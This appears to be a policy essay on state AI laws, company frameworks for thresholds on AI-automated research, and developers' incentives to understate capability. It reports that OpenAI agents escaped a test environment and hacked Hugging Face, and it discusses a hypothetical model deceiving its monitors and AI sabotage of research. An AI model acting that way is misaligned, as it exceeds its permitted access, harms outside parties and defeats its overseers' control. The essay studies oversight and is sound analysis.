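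OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. It had also concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

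The two disagreements here have different legal consequences. The first is about what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and found them unambiguous. If he is right that the safeguards applied to any model with high cyber capability, then OpenAI's judgment about autonomy is irrelevant. Having made that judgment sincerely might not protect OpenAI either, because the good-faith exception covers statements, not compliance with the framework.

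If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on the company's own judgment about an ability it can't measure directly. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, and noted that a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's judgment, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to prove that its model is below a threshold. The law lets the developer set the burden of proof in its framework, and on OpenAI's reading, the company could go ahead because its proxy tests had not shown the ability.

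The timing of the clarification is harder to defend. OpenAI explained its reading in the document released with the model, and The Midas Project reasonably objected that it should have resolved any ambiguity beforehand. A precise framework would have made the dispute much easier to settle. Making companies' own policies binding has the perverse effect of rewarding vagueness, because vague promises are harder to break.

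The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The allegation remains unproven, and OpenAI says it is confident it complied.

### California's later lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different matter, a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experimental tests, while missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

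California mainly alleges that OpenAI failed to control models it knew were dangerous, so the case isn't evidence that the company understated what its models could do. It does show that a developer's public assurances can create legal trouble under older laws, which also offer stronger remedies than SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for the civil penalty. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

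The Attorney General had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. A subpoena can cover internal records that SB 53's summaries leave out, but getting answers may take time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General's office said on the day of the suit that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

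### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended version is much closer to SB 53.

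The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same compute and revenue cutoffs as California. It likewise lets developers write their own thresholds, bans misleading statements with the same good-faith exception, and calls for summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its scope is narrower in that it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a model that a company builds and uses entirely in San Francisco would fall outside it.

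Small differences in wording could matter. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. This gives New York a slightly better basis for objecting to a vague threshold. In California, a developer can also set its own reasonable schedule for internal-use summaries, but in New York it needs the state's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

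New York is also stricter about reporting critical safety incidents. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has, whichever comes first. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and SB 53 doesn't define discovery. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

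Suppose an engineer finds logs showing that a model deceived its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, and a company committee confirms this two weeks later. In New York, the report is due within 72 hours of the engineer finding the logs, assuming that the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it, and report 29 days after the engineer found the logs.

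New York's second trigger is sensible because a developer can't put off the reporting deadline by delaying its own decision. But the trigger applies only to incidents. Neither state sets a deadline for developers to report that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that staff have facts suggesting it has.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. New York's definition is substantively the same, so its shorter deadline might have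 made no difference.

### New York's new office

The RAISE Act creates the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) within New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. DIGIT can send internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General when appropriate. It can also make rules, and may consider requiring additional reporting or publication if this would promote safety and transparency. In principle, it could use this power to ask for fuller accounts of how developers reach their verdicts, which California's Office of Emergency Services can't do under SB 53.

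So far the office has mostly set up registration and reporting procedures. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, covers a registration portal and guidance that internal-use summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. It mentions no adopted regulation that adds to the duties in the Act. The office was also still very small in September, when WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that Hochul had just appointed its first full-time employee, with more to follow, although other department staff were already working on the law.

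Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. They do this by filing a disclosure statement, which they renew at least every two years, and they also pay the office's running costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes nothing about what its models can do. A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information in its statement, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

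New York's Attorney General can seek penalties for misleading statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes New York tougher than California on repeat offenders. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. But the amended Act has no whistleblower section of its own, so it lacks one of California's better ways of finding out that a developer's verdict didn't match the evidence.

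### Adding outside checks

New York is also starting to test models itself, through the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched at Binghamton University in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, which could expose a threshold that is implausibly high or too vague to apply. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore cannot examine an unreleased model that is speeding up research inside a company.

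Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements to California's law but adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. The audits are due annually from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could catch a company that skipped a promised test or applied its threshold differently from the published text. The California and New York laws rely on employees or investigators to reveal such failures.

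A compliance audit is less useful when the definition it checks against is lenient. If a framework counts research as automated only when no person ever looks at a result, an auditor may find that the company applied that definition faithfully and reached the right conclusion under it. For the audit to be more useful, the auditor would have to be free to criticise the definition and to judge whether the company's tests were good enough to support its conclusion.

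Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern who would do this kind of checking. SB 813, as introduced, provided for state-designated private bodies that could certify AI models, so someone other than the developer could make a judgement. However, developers might look for the most lenient certifier if they had several to choose from. AB 1405 provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state and for people to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register could make auditors more careful, but a developer would still need an audit only if another law required one.

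## What do company frameworks require once AI research automation reaches their thresholds?

California and New York leave developers to write their own thresholds, so company policy determines most of what happens when a model becomes able to automate AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promise to do more on security at that point. Only OpenAI has a level at which it must halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards, but it can relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. At all three companies, executives, internal councils or the board make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

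Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Zinner quoted the same definition in November. OpenAI's thresholds come from the second version of its framework, published in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from the third version of its framework, published that September. OpenAI's may have changed since, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company planned a new version. OpenAI was still using its "High" and "Critical" levels in September, when it placed its GPT-6 Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity, but that doesn't show whether the rewrite changed the levels for AI self-improvement or the safeguards tied to them. The frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 had no threshold for automating AI research.

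| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five); or AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation and with more acceleration likely | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Acceleration level: the model speeds up AI development enough to push progress well above historical rates. Automation level: the model can do the work of any Google team improving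 AI, at roughly comparable cost |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance councils |
| What follows | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger tests of safeguards, and reports on all of these; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: tighter security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety case before external release or large-scale internal use |
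| Who outside sees the evidence | An external reviewer, who must get a nearly unredacted report if the public version leaves out important information | Outside testers, where OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible | Governments, which the company aims to inform if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, according to its history of the policy. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in training compute and in how efficiently developers use it. The lower level gave an early warning, because a model might replace a junior researcher long before AI changed the overall pace of progress.

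Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published in February 2026, replaced both levels with a single threshold: AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams or dramatically accelerate it. Acceleration counted as dramatic if two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace took only one year. In the current text, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are reached earlier or are easier to measure, with lighter requirements. The lower level in the March 2025 version was a threshold of this kind.

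Readers soon pointed out that the wording of version 3.0 could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or only that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic changed the wording in version 3.1 to refer to capabilities, which it says it had meant all along.

These two readings differ more than they appear to. Anthropic explains its definition with an example in which a company, in a normal year, trains its models with three times as much compute as the year before, and its researchers make training three times as efficient. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one, so the scale-up has to reach 9 × 9 = 81.

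Now suppose that AI tools double the researchers' productivity, while compute still grows threefold. At best, the researchers fit two years of efficiency gains into one, and the scale-up is

3 (compute) × 9 (efficiency) = 27.

Because progress compounds, a 27-fold gain equals a year and a half of normal progress (9 to the power of 1.5). The true figure would probably be lower, because doubling the labour rarely doubles the results. If the speed at which efficiency improves scales with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's estimate, efficiency rises by a factor of 3 to the power of 1.41, or about 4.7. The total gain is then about 14-fold, or only 1.2 years of normal progress.

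If a company's researchers became twice as productive, the company would have crossed the threshold on one reading. On the other, its pace would have risen by only 20% to 50%, short of the required 100%. To reach 81 with compute growing as before, the researchers would have to make three years' worth of efficiency gains in one year, making training 27 times as efficient. Under the square-root assumption, that would take nine times the labour.

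Anthropic said on its policy page that the April edit didn't significantly change the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the threshold match its intent.

### The July 2026 revision

In version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI is speeding up research a lot but something else is keeping overall progress from speeding up. The pace must now be double the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.

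To see what the extra condition does, suppose a company's best sustained pace before AI tools mattered was 15 points a year on some index of capabilities. Compute has since become harder to buy, and without AI the pace would have dropped to 8 points. With AI it is 17, which is more than double the pace without AI but only 13% above the old record. Under version 3.4, the company is well below the threshold of 30 points.

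Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue. That makes sense if the worry is speed, but less so if it is oversight, because AI accounts for more than half of the company's progress in this example, and staff may understand correspondingly less about how its models were developed. A separate threshold in the policy, for AI systems that could sabotage the company's work, covers some of this concern, but it is based on the harm the systems could do, not on how much of the research they have taken over.

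Several parts of the definition are easier to meet. The company only has to "expect" the doubling, and it only has to be "plausible" that automation explains much of it. Anthropic relied on expectation when it declared the threshold met in November. But it must also seem likely that the trend will lead to even more acceleration, which is another forecast. Two careful people with the same data could disagree at any of these steps, and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to operationalize.

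### What crossing used to require at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to hold it back. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those requirements if another frontier developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

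From October 2024, Anthropic had the burden of proof and had to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. Under version 3.4, its periodic Risk Reports have to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. Stating a belief is easier than demonstrating that a model is far from a threshold, though Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk.

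At the lower of the two research levels, Anthropic's main concern was sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, not theft of the model. If a model reached this level, Anthropic therefore had to identify the most pressing risks from models with bad goals and explain how it had dealt with them. By February 2026 the company found it hard to rule out that its models had reached the level, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the level but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic was therefore already doing much of the paperwork that reaching the level would have required when it replaced the policy two weeks later.

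### What crossing requires now

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the AI research threshold, its own plans are to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
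- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes put together;
- publish Risk Reports on the state of this work, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a top-tier state couldn't use or steal its models to cause catastrophe, that a malicious insider with full access (including the chief executive) couldn't either, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard unless others do.

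Some of Anthropic's plans apply whether or not it has crossed the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the work on its safeguards in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system and comparing it with several months of bug bounties on its biological weapons filters. So when Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, it had already done part of what crossing the threshold required. The company itself was less sure about the rest, and Zinner notes that its filing described it as still "evaluating the implications".

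California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frontier frameworks, but Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. SB 53 might therefore not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, although a misleading public statement about that promise could still be unlawful.

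### When Anthropic must delay

The old pledge to hold back a model still applies in only two situations. Both involve a model that has crossed the AI research threshold, and both depend on competitors.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic must match their safety and delay until it does.

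The commitments don't cover what may be the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic crosses the threshold in March and thinks a rival with weak safeguards will cross it in May. Anthropic has no clear lead and the rival's safety isn't strong, so neither commitment applies. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it doesn't know how close its rivals are, because that duty requires clear or strong evidence. Such uncertainty will be common because rivals keep their best models and their progress secret.

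Anthropic added a sentence in version 3.1 stating that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. It also says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer.

### Why Anthropic made the change, and what critics say

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Models clearly approached them, but the tests couldn't show whether the models had crossed them, and this uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments or other companies that the time had come to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which grades security on a five-step scale and had called the top step "currently not possible" and likely to need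 help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but chose not to because that would have defeated their purpose. This is a fair point, since a company that must either pause or declare itself compliant has an obvious reason to weaken the requirements, and separating goals from commitments at least leaves the goals visible. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

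The new policy may require no delay when the race is close, which is when a duty to delay would matter most. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait a few months and stay ahead, but the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest in a close race. The old footnote also left some room for not delaying, but only as an exception to a general duty. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the rewrite *The end of voluntary pauses*.

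A forum post on the reasoning behind the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, plays down the need for binding promises. It argues that regulators will find it easier to require a safeguard if many developers adopt it, whether or not their commitments were binding. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and those companies then took more interest in the practices.

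thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but doubts that it is a good bargain. Competing for the lead pushes other companies to build powerful AI faster as well as more safely, and he considers Anthropic's standard of safety still far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in part. If that is right, it weakens the argument that Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals in order to influence them.

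Anthropic has since adopted a restriction with no capability threshold. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This is a modest start, since Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but he says the period may grow. The rule has a large advantage over a threshold because Anthropic can't avoid the wait by judging that a model isn't very good at research.

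### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement describes a model that works like a good mid-career engineer. This is fairly low on the scale of automation, since the model still needs someone to tell it what to build, so OpenAI only has to tighten security enough that outsiders can't easily steal the model. The level doesn't restrict how OpenAI's own researchers use it.

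OpenAI can recognise its Critical level in advance, from an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, or afterwards, from the pace of progress. The company's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models. The level would be met if AI cut such a step to about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. This is a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so a company whose progress had tripled would be well over Anthropic's threshold but still short of this part of OpenAI's.

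Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest consequence any of the three companies has attached to research automation. But the framework has no step between High and Critical, so for a model near the Critical threshold, a single judgment determines whether OpenAI must improve security or stop its main business.

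OpenAI can also adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The rationale is that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, holding back OpenAI's own protects the world less. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has built or released such a system. It must also judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

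These conditions are stricter than they might have been, particularly the public acknowledgement. But OpenAI assesses all of them itself, and the argument behind the clause is stronger for some dangers than others. A second model that explains how to make a pathogen may add little risk once a rival has released one. The added risk could be much larger when a second company automates its research, because each company can lose control of its own systems, and a race between them leaves less time to notice if that happens.

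OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, but its competitor clause lets it loosen them if a rival is careless. Under Anthropic's clause, a duty to delay doesn't apply by default, but either a clear lead or careful rivals can trigger it. In a close race with a careless rival, both companies may go ahead, but OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its exception, while Anthropic would have no exception to announce. Anthropic does have to explain itself if it justifies going ahead by comparing its risks with those of other developers. When such a comparison plays a major role, the Risk Report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company.

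### Google DeepMind and internal use

Google DeepMind has two levels for machine-learning research: an acceleration level for a model's effect on progress and an automation level for its ability to do the work itself. A model could reach either one first. The automation level is demanding because the model must be able to replace any team at Google, so one that could replace nine teams out of ten would still be below it.

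The company recommends roughly the third step on RAND's security scale for the acceleration level and the fourth for the automation level. Like Anthropic, it treats some of these measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because one company's security helps much less if others leave equally capable models unprotected.

For AI research, the most important part of Google DeepMind's framework is its rule on internal use. The company already required a safety case before the external launch of a model that had reached a relevant threshold. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its advanced machine-learning research levels. A model that never leaves Google can therefore need a safety case before thousands of copies start running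 experiments.

That closes an obvious gap, but the company still decides what counts as large-scale, and the requirement applies only once the company has found that the model has reached the level. An internal council approves the safety case, and the company doesn't have to show it to anyone outside.

Anthropic's framework requires it to report on some internal models. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and these must cover an unreleased model if the company determines that it poses significantly more risk from automated research or misalignment than the models in earlier reports. This always includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these types. In both cases the duty starts with the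 company's own determination, so a slow assessment delays the report.

### Anthropic's external reviewers

Anthropic's external review is the strongest outside check in the three frameworks, but whether it is required depends largely on the company's own conclusion, which the review is meant to check. Anthropic must commission a full review when a Risk Report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the AI research threshold and the report's public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. If the company concludes that its models are below the threshold, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

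Anthropic has invited reviews without being required to. METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on AI research in February and again after the August report, before the company had declared the threshold met. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but it can stop voluntary reviews more easily than required ones.

When the process applies, a reviewer gets a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board receiving it. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and must be approved by the Trust. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

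The exception for confidential information can cover a lot, judging by how heavily Anthropic redacted METR's separate, deeper assessment of the company's pace of progress. For that assessment, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He may be right, but it means that the evidence most relevant to this threshold is also the evidence a company has the best excuse to withhold.

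A reviewer can't overrule Anthropic's verdict. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report before sharing it with the board and the Trust, so a reviewer will often be commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says it will work towards having the review finished before the board considers the report, and may later require this. It also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

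Employees are another possible check. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and they can report suspected breaches anonymously. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the complete report. They now get a version with minimal redactions. The company said it made the change because it was growing and some material was too sensitive to share so widely.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

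In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match this. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and that he wanted legislation to include them too.

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations will have access to Anthropic's internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

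If Anthropic delivers this, embedded evaluators could catch understatement that a reviewer would miss by seeing only the evidence the company chose to write up. They could notice, for example, that staff had stopped writing code months before a report described AI as a useful assistant, or that nobody had run the test most likely to show a crossing. Their announced role is to verify, report and monitor, and doesn't include overruling a verdict or blocking a model. How much they can tell the public will matter a great deal, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted.

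Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord extends a milder form of outside checking to more companies. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. It matters most for companies such as Meta and xAI, which had made fewer commitments of this type. But the accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, according to NDTV Profit. An auditor who disputed a company's verdict would therefore have to persuade the company to change it.

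## When does a developer gain by judging its model below a threshold?

A developer gains financially by judging its model below a threshold when crossing would cost more than it expects to lose from a wrong verdict. Suppose that its model has reached the threshold and the developer knows it. If it says so, it pays the cost of crossing, C, which covers safeguards, delay, scrutiny and lost revenue. If it announces that the model is below the threshold, it saves C but takes two risks. Someone may find out, with probability p, and then the developer pays a fine, F, and suffers other losses, R, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The missing safeguards may also lead to harm. The developer's own expected share of that harm is H, which it bears whether or not anyone discovers the false verdict. Understating therefore pays if

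C > p(F + R) + H.

This treats the developer as risk-neutral and interested only in money. Many people at these companies care about catastrophes for other reasons, which a larger H can represent. It also assumes that a developer that understates never pays C. A regulator that discovers a false verdict will probably order the safeguards anyway, in which case R should include their cost.

### How large would the penalties have to be?

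All the figures here are invented, except the legal limits on fines. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold delays its release by 30 days, and each day costs the developer $10 million, then C is $300 million. Setting R and H to zero isolates the effect of a fine.

Under a law like California's, which caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, a single fine can't deter a developer that would save $300 million, even if discovery is certain. A court might count a repeated statement as several violations, but it would have to count 300 for the expected fines to equal the savings, or 3,000 if the chance of discovery were 10%.

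The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. A fine of that size deters under-reporting once p exceeds 25% (300 ÷ 1,200). If the company expects the Commission to impose only half the maximum, p has to exceed 50%.

For the state law to deter when p is 10%, other losses have to do nearly all the work:

0.1 × ($1 million + R) = $300 million, so R = $2,999 million.

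A loss of $3 billion is plausible. It is 0.6% of the value of a $500 billion company, and news of a serious deception could easily lower the share price by more than that. But if the company can plausibly call its verdict an honest mistake, R may be close to zero. Fear of a scandal therefore probably deters outright lies much better than it deters weak tests or lenient definitions.

C is uncertain too. Some customers will wait for a delayed model, so part of the $10 million a day is only postponed. If C is really $100 million, the EU fine deters once p exceeds about 8%. But if crossing means stopping work for 180 days, C is $1.8 billion, and a $1.2 billion fine can't deter by itself even if discovery is certain. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, therefore gives a stronger motive to understate than Anthropic's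 threshold, which mostly leads to research and reports. Strict consequences protect people better when a developer declares a crossing, but they also make the developer less likely to declare one.

H, the developer's own expected loss, is often smaller than the total expected harm because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that the missing safeguards would cost $300 million, and that leaving them out adds a 1-in-2,000 chance of a disaster that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, more than three times the cost of the safeguards. But if the company is worth $500 billion, H is at most $250 million, so the company still gains by understating its model's capabilities unless the expected penalties exceed $50 million.

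H may be higher for AI research automation than for other dangers, because an AI agent that sabotages research or misuses chips hurts its own developer first, while the victims of a biological attack are mostly outsiders. Better security also stops rivals from stealing the model. A developer may want many of these safeguards regardless of any threshold, and those safeguards shouldn't count towards C.

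### A speed-up of 1.8, give or take 0.4

So far we have assumed that the developer knows its model is over the threshold, but usually it has only an estimate. Suppose the threshold is a 2.0-fold speed-up in progress and the developer's estimate is 1.8, with a standard error of 0.4, meaning that estimates of this kind typically miss by about 0.4. The threshold is then half a standard error above the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve and the developer has no other evidence, there is about a 31% chance that the true speed-up is above 2.0.

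The right conclusion depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 2.0, the estimate has a standard error of 0.4, and the standard of proof is 95% confidence. If the company may assume that the model is below the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise, only an estimate above about 2.66 (2.0 + 1.64 × 0.4) counts as a crossing. If it must instead show that the model is below, it needs an estimate under about 1.34 (2.0 − 1.64 × 0.4). With an estimate between 1.34 and 2.66, the company can go ahead under the first rule, but under the second it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

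If the true speed-up is 2.3, a developer that waits for evidence of a crossing will detect it less than one time in five, while one that must rule out a crossing will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the true speed-up is 1.5, the developer that must rule out a crossing will take on the burden of a crossing unnecessarily about two times in three. A developer may therefore have reasonable as well as selfish grounds for objecting to that burden.

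The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to measure precisely. With a standard error of 0.1, the same estimate of 1.8 would leave only a 2% chance of being above 2.0, and the model would pass under either rule. A developer that has to rule out a crossing therefore has a reason to measure this precisely. If the developer can instead wait for evidence of a crossing, it has a reason not to improve its measurements, because imprecise ones rarely provide that evidence.

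Uncertainty weakens the deterrent as well. The cost of crossing is certain, but the penalties and the harm arise only if the model really is above the threshold. If q is the chance of that, a verdict of "below" pays if

C > q × [p(F + R) + H].

With q at 31%, and R and H still at zero, the EU-sized fine deters only if p exceeds about 81%, up from 25%. The required p could be higher still, since a law may excuse a reasonable mistake. A developer that says "below" and publishes its 31% isn't understating anything, but it saves the same C as one that says "below" and hides it. An outsider who sees only the verdict can't tell the two apart.

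Having several estimates makes understatement easier. Suppose the true speed-up is 2.1 and the company estimates it by four independent methods, each with a standard error of 0.4. There is an 87% chance that at least one estimate comes out below 2.0, and the lowest will be about 1.7 on average. The company could publish only the lowest estimate and describe its method accurately.

The 31% also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but tests tend to miss abilities. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise five company frameworks, most of them from early 2025, for making little or no allowance for this. If the speed-up estimate rests partly on such tests, the real chance that the speed-up is above 2.0 is more than 31%.

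### When silence is bad news

A regulator may be able to learn from what a developer chooses not to show. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the classic argument with the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer can't see inside before paying. The seller knows the number and may say as little as it likes, but it can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee.

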